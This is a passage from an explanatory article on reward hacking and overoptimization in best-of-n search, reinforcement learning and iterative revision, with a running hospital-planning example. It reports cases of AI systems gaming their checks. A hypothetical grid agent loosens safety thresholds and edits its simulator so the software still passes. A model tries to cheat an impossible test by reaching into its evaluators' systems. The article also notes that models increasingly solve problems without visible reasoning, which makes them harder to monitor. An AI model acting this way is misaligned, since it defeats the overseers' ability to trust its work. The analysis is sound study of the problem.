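The paper also proposes a way to stop early without knowing which answers are correct. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated crossing. With the Allen Institute's reward model and a limit of 8,192 candidates, it used 32% fewer drafts and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the subset with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 5.7% to 11.6%, but stopping at 32 candidates would have given 19.0%. The method assumes that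 correct answers score higher on average, which was false in 11% of cases. It is harder to apply to hospital plans, because they don't divide neatly into right and wrong.

### Is best-of-n a poor method?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that when the winner's mark is so unreliable, a better selection rule can get more out of the same drafts and marks. They measure *regret*, the gap between the average true value of what the search selects and that of a better planner's output.

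Regret depends partly on ε², the average squared error of the marks on ordinary drafts. It also depends on *coverage*, the density ratio of the better planner to the base distribution, averaged over the plans the better planner produces. A lower number means the base distribution covers those plans better, which makes the better planner easier to match. If 1 plan in 64 is good and the better planner picks at random among the good ones, the coverage is 64.

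Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule there is some case in which

$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac14\sqrt{\text{coverage}\times\varepsilon^2}$$

When coverage is 64 and the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule can fall 0.2 short. Drawing more candidates doesn't remove this limit, because the marks lack the information needed to do better.

Best-of-n can do about as well as any rule if n is well chosen and no plan's density ratio is very large. Huang and colleagues show that if only the average ratio is small, best-of-n can fall short of what is achievable, and it gets worse once n is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes a planner for making some plans much more likely than before. It uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the density ratio and so penalizes a few large increases more than KL divergence would.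 With this method, extra drafts no longer do harm past a certain point, which depends on the strength of the penalty.

Adam Block, a coauthor of that paper, later reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by *win rate*, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than an unselected one. It also replaces squared error with *pairwise error*, roughly how often the score and the true value disagree about which of two ordinary drafts is better. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule, up to a logarithmic factor.

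The choice of measure changes the conclusion because some plans are rare but very valuable. Suppose 1 plan in 10,000 is worth 100 and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the reviewer ranks the others perfectly but gives the exceptional plan an ordinary score. A planner that always produced the exceptional plan would be worth 100, while best-of-64 would be worth about 1, a regret of about 99. But best-of-64's win rate against an unselected plan would still be about 98.5%, and the reviewer's pairwise error would be tiny because the exceptional plan appears in only 1 pair in 5,000.

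Huang's lower bound relies on such cases. When every answer is either right or wrong, no answer can be exceptionally valuable, and a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal according to both papers.

Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more meaningful measure, because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true value. This is reasonable for chat answers but suits the hospital less well, since a win rate ignores how bad a losing plan is. (Rare catastrophic plans need a guarantee of their own.)

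Too many candidates can do harm even when plans are judged by win rate. Best-of-n makes any plan at most n times as likely, so it can multiply the pairwise error rate by up to n. If the reviewer misranks 1 in 1,000 pairs of ordinary plans, it misranks at most 6.4% of pairs that match a best-of-64 winner with an ordinary plan. With 1,000 candidates, this bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error. For a reviewer who misranks one pair in five, the bound reaches 100% at only five candidates, though the actual error may be much lower.

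As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose what is in effect a quantilizer. The planner writes N drafts and picks one at random from the top 1/M, such as the best 10 of 640 when M is 64. Their bound on the pairwise error then grows with M instead of N, so extra drafts no longer weaken the guarantee. But the right choice of M still depends on how often the reviewer is wrong.

### Penalizing unfamiliar plans

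Another approach is to keep the highest-score rule but lower the scores that seem least trustworthy. *From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, does this by training a second, smaller network to predict how the reward model represents ordinary answers internally. The network's predictions tend to be poor for unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score.

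The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the second network on the model's answers to school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. They tested it on other GSM8K questions and on two harder sets. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
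|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best.

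Training the second network doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, but choosing the penalty's weight does, at least to check that it works. With 512 candidates on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% at a weight of 0.8. The best weight also depends on how reliable the reward model is.

The method relies on misleading answers being unusual. If half of the hospital AI's ordinary drafts leave out the allergy notes, the network will learn to treat the omission as normal and won't penalize it. It might penalize an unusually thorough plan instead.

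### Tuning the amount of selection

Soft best-of-n makes the search depend less on the very top scores, so it helps most when the approval score is poor. In their theory of the method, Aminian and colleagues measure that score's errors with an adjustable average that ranges from the ordinary average squared error to the square of the single largest error. A score that is accurate on nearly every draft can therefore count as poor if it is badly wrong about a few.

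The theory assumes that scores and true values stay within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors. Smoothing also requires choosing a temperature, which sets how random the selection is. If the reviewer is reliable, too much randomness rejects good plans, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how reliable the reviewer is.

HedgeTune uses true values to choose the amount of selection. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe it as a one-time calibration on a set of answers that have both an approval score and a true value. It converts each approval score to a percentile rank u between 0 and 1, and writes V(u) for the true value at that rank. The best n is where a small increase no longer changes the expected true value:

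$$\int_0^1 V(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for roughly the top 1/n of plans. Increasing n gives those plans more weight and all the others less. The equation holds when the resulting gain and loss balance.

Suppose true value equals the percentile rank except at the very top, where every plan is a worthless counterfeit. If counterfeits make up the top 5% of plans, the best n is 4. If they make up 1%, it is 9 or 10, and if they make up 0.1%, it is 31. In this example the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the counterfeit share, so halving the share raises the best n by only about 40%.

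Khalaf and colleagues tested the method in an artificial setting where the score and the true value disagreed only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n at the best temperature beat ordinary best-of-n by around 10%. They also tested it with small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak where true value rose and then fell, but where the score was always misleading, the best choice was not to select at all.

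HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true value has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem fails for some bounded true values, although Khalaf and colleagues state it for all of them. For example, suppose the lowest-scoring half of plans are bad, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are bad and the top 0.1% are good. The chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good is 40% with one candidate, 61% with 3, about 5% with 45 and 99% with 5,000. The theorem does hold if true value has at most one peak or trough as the score's percentile rank rises. A hospital would need to check this condition before assuming that there is only one turning point as n grows.

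The calibration also needs true values for the plans that matter most. At n = 64, the equation compares the top 1.5% of plans with the rest. If the hospital checked 1,000 randomly chosen plans, only about 15 would be in that group. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive model could supply the true values, but this helps only if that model doesn't share the reviewer's blind spots.

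## How much search a reviewer's knowledge can support

Calibrating a cap requires true values for the highest-scoring plans, which few hospitals will have. It would be easier to base the cap on how much the reviewer already knows, for example on the number of plans they have compared. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better under search, but they found no clear rule for how much better. In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed that the number of candidates can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. They derived this rule from a simple model and tested only part of it.

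### A ceiling set by comparisons

The model starts with a huge stock of possible plans, whose true values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Before any request arrives, people compare M pairs of plans and record which plan in each pair is better. The request then makes each plan relevant with probability p, and a planner that knows the comparison results picks one relevant plan. The planner's base distribution ignores value, so a plan drawn from it without selection is worth μ on average.

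Farias and colleagues prove that selection can raise the average true value by at most

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the limit on KL divergence in nats. The proof treats the two quantities in braces separately.

The first limit comes from K, the KL divergence between the selected and unselected plans. The values of unselected plans follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Raising the average by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, and shifting the whole curve upward achieves this minimum. A planner limited to K nats can therefore gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows the true value of every plan. Best-of-64 uses 3.17 nats, so its gain can't exceed 2.52 standard deviations, and with a perfect reviewer it would gain 2.34.

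The second limit comes from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different plans, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the request. The comparisons give the planner no information about any other plan, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the planner picks the best of the roughly 2pM relevant plans that were compared, and the best of k draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 ln k) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of taking an unknown plan when all the known ones are bad. This half of the proof favors the planner by assuming that the comparisons reveal the exact value of every plan they include.

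A planner can still get fairly close to the ceiling if people choose the comparisons well. In the construction that Farias and colleagues use, people take about √(2M) plans (141 for 10,000 comparisons) and compare every pair once. This ranks the plans, and the planner picks the highest-ranked relevant one or, if K is small, the highest-ranked of a random few. With enough comparisons, ranking the plans by their share of wins works almost as well even if the comparisons contain random mistakes. For large M and K, the gain from this method is at least about what the formula gives with p√(2M) in place of 1 + 2pM.

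### From comparisons to drafts

Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), extra KL divergence no longer raises the ceiling. If K is well below that point, the planner misses gains that the comparisons could support. Farias and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow like ln(pM). This lets the number of drafts grow roughly in proportion to pM, since best-of-n has a KL divergence of about ln n − 1.

In the table, 1 plan in 10 is relevant. The last two columns give the number of drafts at which the divergence of best-of-n reaches the limit from the proof and the limit from the construction.

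| Comparisons (M) | Ceiling on the gain | Drafts, limit from the proof | Drafts, limit from the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.26σ | 550 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3.90σ | 5,400 | 37 |
| 100,000 | 4.45σ | 54,000 | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.94σ | 540,000 | 380 |

A thousand times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only about half, but it allows a search a thousand times as large.

The last two columns are too far apart to set a cap. Farias and colleagues say their two bounds on the gain are within a factor of √2 of each other, which is right in the limit if p stays fixed while M grows. But the gain depends on the square root of a logarithm, so a small difference in the gain corresponds to a very large difference in the number of drafts. With a million comparisons, a hospital setting a safe maximum would have to choose between 380 and 540,000 drafts.

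The hospital would also have to know p. Farias and colleagues treat it as a stylized measure of how well comparisons made for one request carry over to another. They give no way to estimate it and don't need one, because p hardly affects the gain. But overestimating p tenfold would make the cap on drafts ten times too high.

The theorem also doesn't show that exceeding the limit does harm. In the construction, each plan's approval score is its expected true value given the comparisons. The average score of the plan the planner picks therefore equals its average true value, which rises with more search and then levels off, but never falls. A real reward model could overrate plans that nobody has compared, but in the construction those plans are still worth μ on average, so choosing them would at worst erase the gains from search.

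The theory from Huang and colleagues points to a much slower rule. For scores between 0 and 1, and apart from constants and logarithms, they bound the regret of best-of-n by

$$\frac{\text{coverage}}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where ε is the typical error of the score on ordinary drafts. The first term falls as more drafts make it likelier that the pool contains a good plan. The second is the cost of the reviewer's errors, which doubles when the number of drafts quadruples. The sum is smallest when n is proportional to ε to the power −2/3, so a reviewer who is ten times as accurate supports only about 4.6 times as many drafts.

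If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons (M), as the error of an average does, then under Huang's bound the best number of drafts (n) grows with the cube root of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify about 8 times as many drafts by this rule and 500 times as many by the other. Huang's bound is more cautious because it covers the worst case. Huang and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimization begins, especially for a single request.

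### Testing the height of the peak

Farias and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot requests, had a small Qwen model write 600 answers to each, and used the gold model to label 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they ran best-of-n against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which is about 8 nats of optimization.

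For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest average gold score and recorded that score. They fitted the curve a + b√(ln M) to these peaks and compared it with three alternatives. For the smallest proxy, the curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M without the square root, 80.3% for one in √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the peak gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, but weaker evidence for the square-root form. The difference between 99.2% and 99.0% was not statistically significant, and when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about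 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the tilted distribution.

The law also held even though the gold scores didn't follow bell curves. On the four prompts the researchers examined, very high scores were rarer than in a bell curve.

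The experiment matches the theory less closely than the fit suggests. Each answer in the training data appeared in only one pair. In the theoretical model, such data would show only which plans had won their one comparison, so the gain could never exceed 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs people compared. The test answers were also new, so the planner in the model would have known nothing about them. All of the gain in the experiment came from the proxy's ability to generalize, which the theory represents only through p.

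The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, while keeping 300 comparisons for each, so the results can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied requests. For a hospital, more comparisons would mean reviewing more plans for moving patient records, and more varied requests would mean reviewing plans for many other projects.

A cap on n depends on where the peak is, which the experiment didn't test. The paper plots full curves for a few of the smallest proxies but fits no law to the n at which they peak. The advice implies that the best n should grow about 500-fold (for example, from 16 drafts to 8,000) over the range of comparisons in the experiment. Until someone checks this, the evidence supports a forecast of the gain from the best possible search, but not a rule for when to stop searching.

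### The information a safe objective must carry

A second model leads to a far more pessimistic answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it safely. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

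One example from Marklund and colleagues is an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing scores on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator so that the software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

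Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best average result an agent can achieve with no information about the environment or what people want. For the grid, this is roughly the status quo, because an agent acting at random would rarely get a change accepted. The *primordial value* is the average result when an agent understands the environment thoroughly and pursues the best goal anyone could choose without knowing what people want. They expect it to be close to zero, because such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

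Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. If the threshold is as high as it can be, at the contemporary value, then doing slightly worse than the status quo is a catastrophe. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on where someone sets the threshold.

The theorem also uses *attainability*, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Let v be the threshold, b a baseline slightly above the primordial value (it adds half a standard deviation), and a the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's average performance reaches v, its objective must contain at least

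$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\,\right]$$

bits of information about what people want. These are different from bits of optimization. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

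The proof is easiest to follow in a special case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe and 1% are safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer has to write the objective without knowing which one. The agent will then bring about the highest-scoring outcome in the attainable group. For the result to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome has to be safe in about half of the groups. With no information about preferences, it would be safe in 1% of them. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits of that information per group, or 2.33 million bits for all the groups.

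| Baseline | Attainability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 740 bits | 740,000 bits | 740 million bits |
| 0.01 | 2,300 bits | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9,000 bits | 9 million bits | 9 billion bits |

The baseline has little effect, while the number of bits is inversely proportional to attainability.

The required 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, although Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive. Collecting that much information from yes-or-no comparisons would take at least eight times as many as Farias and colleagues used. That would be expensive, but a large developer could do it. The information in an objective can also come from other sources, such as the human writing that a reward model was trained on before any comparisons.

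Marklund and colleagues reach larger figures by suggesting that specifying one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets is the number of bits needed to find *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were about as rare as one particular result of 16 trillion coin flips.

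### When one outcome says nothing about another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that losing the allergy notes on one ward is bad would learn nothing about losing them on the next. The bits add up over the million groups because of this assumption, which is plainly false of real preferences. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version that partly relaxes the assumption.

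In that version, the outcomes fall into known categories. All the outcomes in a category are equally good, but knowing the value of one category doesn't help predict the value of another. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of a whole category, meaning the agent's chance of bringing about some outcome in it.

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes into categories may not help much. If similar outcomes are always attainable together or not at all, a category is no more likely to be attainable than a single outcome, and the bound is still 2.3 million bits. If instead each category contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given category 63% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits.

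The hospital seems closer to the second case. A move can end with complete records and unharmed patients in countless detailed ways, and a capable planner can probably find one of them in almost any hospital. The formula uses the most attainable category, so the bound falls to a few bits if the agent can nearly always reach even one category, such as the old system carrying on as before. The theorem then no longer rules out that a few bits would make an objective safe, though it doesn't prove that they would.

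The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. A reviewer who reads 64 finished plans doesn't need to have ranked every possible outcome beforehand, and naming the best of the 64 takes only 6 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent works, using feedback from people and questions from the agent. But a reviewer who sees the plans can still misjudge their consequences, as happens with the allergy notes.

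### A little optimization is better than none

The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent that starts by choosing evenly among the best behaviours available without any information, then shifts toward those with higher scores. This produces the tilted distribution, which weights each behaviour by exp(s × score), where s is the optimization pressure. When s is zero, the agent ignores the score.

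The theorem is that for any amount of information about preferences, however small, some objective containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some pressure above zero. It requires only that the starting behaviours sometimes differ in true value.

To prove this, Marklund and colleagues choose an objective that scores each behaviour by a small fraction of its true value plus independent noise. As s rises from zero, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the starting behaviours. The noise adds nothing to this covariance, so the rate is the small fraction times the variance of the true value, which is positive. If the fraction is 0.1 and the true values have a standard deviation of 1, the average true value initially rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of s.

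This result gives only the slope at the starting point. The proof doesn't show how far the agent can optimize before true value starts to fall, or whether the improvement is large enough to notice. It also uses a convenient objective whose errors are unrelated to the plan, whereas a hospital has to work with the reviewer it has. If that reviewer tends to prefer the worse of the AI's ordinary plans, the covariance is negative and even the slightest selection does harm.

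Khalaf and colleagues offer a practical way to apply this kind of limited pressure, called *Best-of-Poisson* sampling. The planner generates a random number of drafts, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of random events), and keeps the best. When the scores are percentile ranks, this uses at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the tilted distribution with the same average score. The hospital could adjust the pressure smoothly by changing the average number of drafts. But finding the right setting takes the same calibration against true values as before, and the true value of a hospital plan may not be known until someone has carried it out.

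### A plateau or a catastrophe

Both models describe what happens when a planner searches further than its information about preferences can guide it, and both assume that the value of one option gives no information about the value of another. In Farias's model, the gain from search levels off or, with a poor proxy, disappears, while in Marklund's the agent ends up far worse off than if it had done nothing.

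The main difference between the two models is how good an unfamiliar option is compared with the planner's ordinary behaviour. In Farias's model they are equally good on average, so a planner that runs out of information and picks a plan nobody has assessed does as well as it would have without selection. In Marklund's model, ordinary behaviour is much better than an arbitrary attainable outcome, because the status quo is decent and most other arrangements of the world are not. A planner that runs out of information there picks something close to an arbitrary outcome and loses what the status quo provided.

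Suppose ordinary plans for the hospital are worth 0 on average, and unfamiliar plans that look excellent to the reviewer are worth −5. Farias's ceiling on the gain from known plans would still hold, but exceeding the limit could now lose 5 points. Counting the reviewer's comparisons wouldn't reveal this possible loss, because it depends on plans that nobody has compared.

Experiments have found losses that a plateau can't explain. The smallest solver in Wang's study, for example, ended well below where it started. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which can make a model often write answers that it almost never wrote before training. Selecting among a few dozen drafts is usually closer to Farias's model, because the AI would sometimes have written even an unfamiliar draft anyway. Marklund's model fits better when the planner has already searched hard before it writes a draft.

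## Search that candidate counts and KL divergence miss

If a planner searches before it writes a draft and then submits a single plan, candidate counts and KL divergence don't register the search. KL divergence can also rise steeply when nothing has put pressure on the reviewer. A hospital that compared two planners by these measures could therefore easily worry about the wrong one.

### Ten nats by two routes

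Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of 60,000 drafts can each move a planner 10 nats from its base distribution, but they apply different amounts of pressure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in true value, and reached a larger divergence before true value started to fall.

Best-of-n can only choose among drafts that the planner already writes, so its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the planner that the previous step produced, so the changes build on one another. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled the divergence.

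When the researchers plotted true value against the approval score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. They suggest the approval score as another possible measure of the amount of optimization, since the search directly raises it. However, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the approval score to reach the same true value, and it later peaked at a higher true value than best-of-n did.

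A hospital could compare two planners by checking how much each had raised the same reviewer's average mark. A cap on that increase would be strange, though, because it would also limit a planner that wrote better plans.

Counting candidates has a similar problem when the model does separate research for each one. In WebGPT, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning, and OpenAI suggests that this was partly because the model visited many more websites over 64 attempts. Some of the apparent gain from selection may therefore have come from having more information.

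Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a planner increase the KL divergence without affecting the approval score or the true value. Suppose every hospital plan has 20 places where the planner chooses between two equally good words, each half the time. Training that fixes all 20 choices adds 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, of KL divergence. Best-of-n would need about 2.9 million drafts to reach the same divergence, even though fixing the words doesn't change the reviewer's score.

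Very small changes can also matter a great deal if they affect a critical step. Suppose half of the AI's plans keep the old database running until staff have checked the new one. Training the AI to leave out that step every time takes only 0.69 nats, about the same as picking the best of four drafts. A cap of 3 nats would allow this change but forbid the harmless change in wording.

### What a KL penalty did

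To keep a planner near its base distribution, developers subtract a penalty from the score for every nat of divergence. In Gao's experiment, this penalty improved true value no more than stopping the training early did.

The penalty raised the planner's approval score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. A developer who watched only the approval score would have concluded that the penalty made the planner improve more per nat.

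The result may not hold under other training settings. Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which also has a built-in penalty that discourages the planner from moving far from a *recent* version of itself. This penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, and they don't know why. So the experiment is weak evidence against KL penalties in general, but better evidence that people who use a penalty still have to work out where to stop, which is also the difficulty with a cap.

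### Search inside one draft

Many current models reason at length before they answer. The hospital's AI might consider moving everything in one weekend, decide that the reviewer would object to the staffing, try a ward-by-ward move, drop the conversion of the allergy notes to save time, and submit one plan. The number of candidates is one. If the base distribution is what the AI normally submits, the KL divergence is zero, because nobody selected among its submissions. Turning up the reasoning effort lets the AI consider more options but changes neither figure.

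The pressure this puts on the reviewer depends on how well the AI can guess the reviewer's marks. Suppose it compares 64 options in its reasoning, its guesses correlate at 0.7 with the marks, and both follow bell curves. The highest of 64 guesses is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the plan it submits will score on average 0.7 × 2.34, or 1.64, standard deviations above the average option. The hospital would get about the same result by having the reviewer mark 12 drafts and choosing the best.

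The AI can only exploit errors that it can predict. It has no way of knowing that the reviewer will misread a table on Tuesday afternoon, so this kind of luck doesn't affect which option it picks. But it may well know that reviewers prefer short plans. Searching inside one draft therefore seeks out the errors that reviewers have in common, and a second reviewer is unlikely to catch those. (Longer reasoning also finds real mistakes, so it can raise true value as well.)

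One could reasonably try to measure the hidden search by using the plans the AI produces without reasoning as the base distribution. But the KL divergence is hard to compute, because the probability of a plan after reasoning is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to list.

Counting the options that an AI considers in its written reasoning would be more direct, but it would miss whatever the AI works out without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, reports that models with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better, are also better at reasoning without writing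 out the steps. If models keep getting better at this, their written reasoning will cover less and less of the search.

An agent with tools can fit even more search into one attempt, and some of that search may be aimed at the evaluator. AISI describes a test of hacking skills that was impossible to solve because it had been set up wrongly. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A log of only the final answers would have contained none of this activity.

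A cap on submitted drafts would give developers a reason to move more of the search into the reasoning, where the cap doesn't apply. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) made a similar argument in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* against a proposal to limit models partly by their perplexity. Kaplan objected that such a limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

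### Ten answers and 1,024 plans

So far the reviewer has scored a fixed set of drafts. In practice, a reviewer often rejects a plan and the planner revises it. Evolutionary search similarly changes the best plan so far, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Each new draft depends on feedback on earlier ones, so the best-of-n formula no longer applies.

Suppose the hospital plan has ten sections, and the AI has two versions of each. It submits a plan, changes one section at a time, and asks the reviewer to approve or reject each change. After ten answers, it has settled on one version of every section. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers, and each leads to a different final plan.

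Now suppose all 1,024 plans are equally good, but the reviewer overrates one version of each section by a point and underrates the other by a point. The AI doesn't know in advance which is which. Ten answers are enough to find the most overrated plan, whose mark is ten points too high. Across all the plans, the errors have a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 points, so this plan is about 3.16 standard deviations above the average. Picking the highest-rated of 1,024 plans with independent, bell-curve errors would give about 3.25 standard deviations on average, so ten revisions exploit the reviewer's errors about as much as choosing from a thousand candidates.

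This is close to the worst case, and it needs several things to be true:

- The reviewer's errors come in separate parts, so that an answer about one section applies to every plan that contains it.
- Each answer is reliable and shows which version the reviewer overrates.
- The AI uses the answers to look for approval. If the reviewer were right about the sections, the same ten answers would lead to the best plan.

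If the reviewer's errors on different plans are independent, feedback on one plan gives no information about the others. The expected gain from ten submissions is then at most about 1.54 standard deviations, the same as from picking the best of ten candidates. Ten rounds of feedback can therefore be equivalent to anything from ten candidates or fewer to about a thousand, depending on how the reviewer's errors are related.

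Real planners can run many more than ten rounds. In the earlier example of a plan with 100 independent decisions, checking the decisions separately took about 200 tries. The best-of-n formula gives 4.3 nats for 200 candidates. But the AI had only one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of writing the final plan unaided, so a search that reliably produces that plan has a KL divergence of 69 nats.

### A bound based on information

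Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit for a very similar problem in statistics. In one example, a researcher with data on 2,000 genes reports the one that correlates most strongly with weight loss. The correlation will probably be weaker in a new study, for the same reason that the hospital's winning plan does worse than its score. The problem is harder to analyze when people look at the data, change the question and look again, as they usually do.

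Their solution is to measure how much the final choice depends on the errors. In the hospital's terms, let I be the *mutual information* between the reviewer's marks and the plan that the AI ends up choosing, in nats. It is zero if the choice has nothing to do with the errors in the marks, and it grows as the choice follows them more closely. If each plan's error averages zero and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

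$$\big|\,\text{average mark} - \text{average true value}\,\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

for the chosen plan.

When the reviewer picks the best of m equally good plans with independent errors, each plan is equally likely to win, so I is ln m. For 64 plans the bound is 2.88σ, while the actual average is 2.34σ if the errors follow a bell curve. Russo and Zou note that the bound and the average get closer as m grows.

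The same bound applies to revision. Ten approve-or-reject answers carry at most 10 bits, or 6.93 nats (ln 1,024). If the AI learns about the reviewer's errors only through these answers, the mark can exceed the true value by at most 3.72σ on average, the same limit as for choosing the best of 1,024 candidates. The ten-section plan reaches 3.16σ, fairly close to that limit.

The bound loosens quickly as feedback gets richer. Ten marks, each a whole number from 1 to 10, allow ten billion different sequences, which raises the bound to 6.8σ. Written comments can carry far more information than marks, so after a few rounds of them the bound is barely informative, even if most comments address real faults in the plan.

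Russo and Zou also prove that the information from successive answers adds up, however the analyst chooses the next question. They imagine setting an information budget in advance, based on the amount of data and how much bias the analyst can tolerate. Each answer uses part of the budget, and the guarantee holds only if the analysis stops when the budget runs out. This is probably the closest the literature comes to a budget for plan review that still works when the planner revises the plan.

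Such a budget can allow more search than a count of candidates would. If one of 64 plans is much better than the others, it will win almost regardless of the reviewer's errors, so I is close to zero and so is the bias. Russo and Zou simulated this with 1,000 estimates, one of which had a higher true value than the rest, and found that the bias shrank as the gap grew.

Randomness also allows more search within the same budget. Picking at random among the best 10 of 640 equally good plans uses ln 64 nats, the same as picking the best of 64. The hospital could also add random noise to each mark before the AI sees it. If the reviewer's errors follow a bell curve and the noise has the same spread, each mark carries at most 0.35 nats about the errors. Ten marks carry at most 3.47 nats, which gives the same bound as picking the best of 32. Russo and Zou show that if the noise increases gradually,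 the error of the kth answer grows no faster than the fourth root of k, apart from a constant. Without noise, it can grow with the square root. Over 10,000 answers, the fourth root gives a factor of 10 and the square root a factor of 100.

Blurred marks are also less useful for improving the plan. Particle physicists accept a similar drawback in blind analysis, where they work on deliberately distorted data and look at the real figures only at the end.

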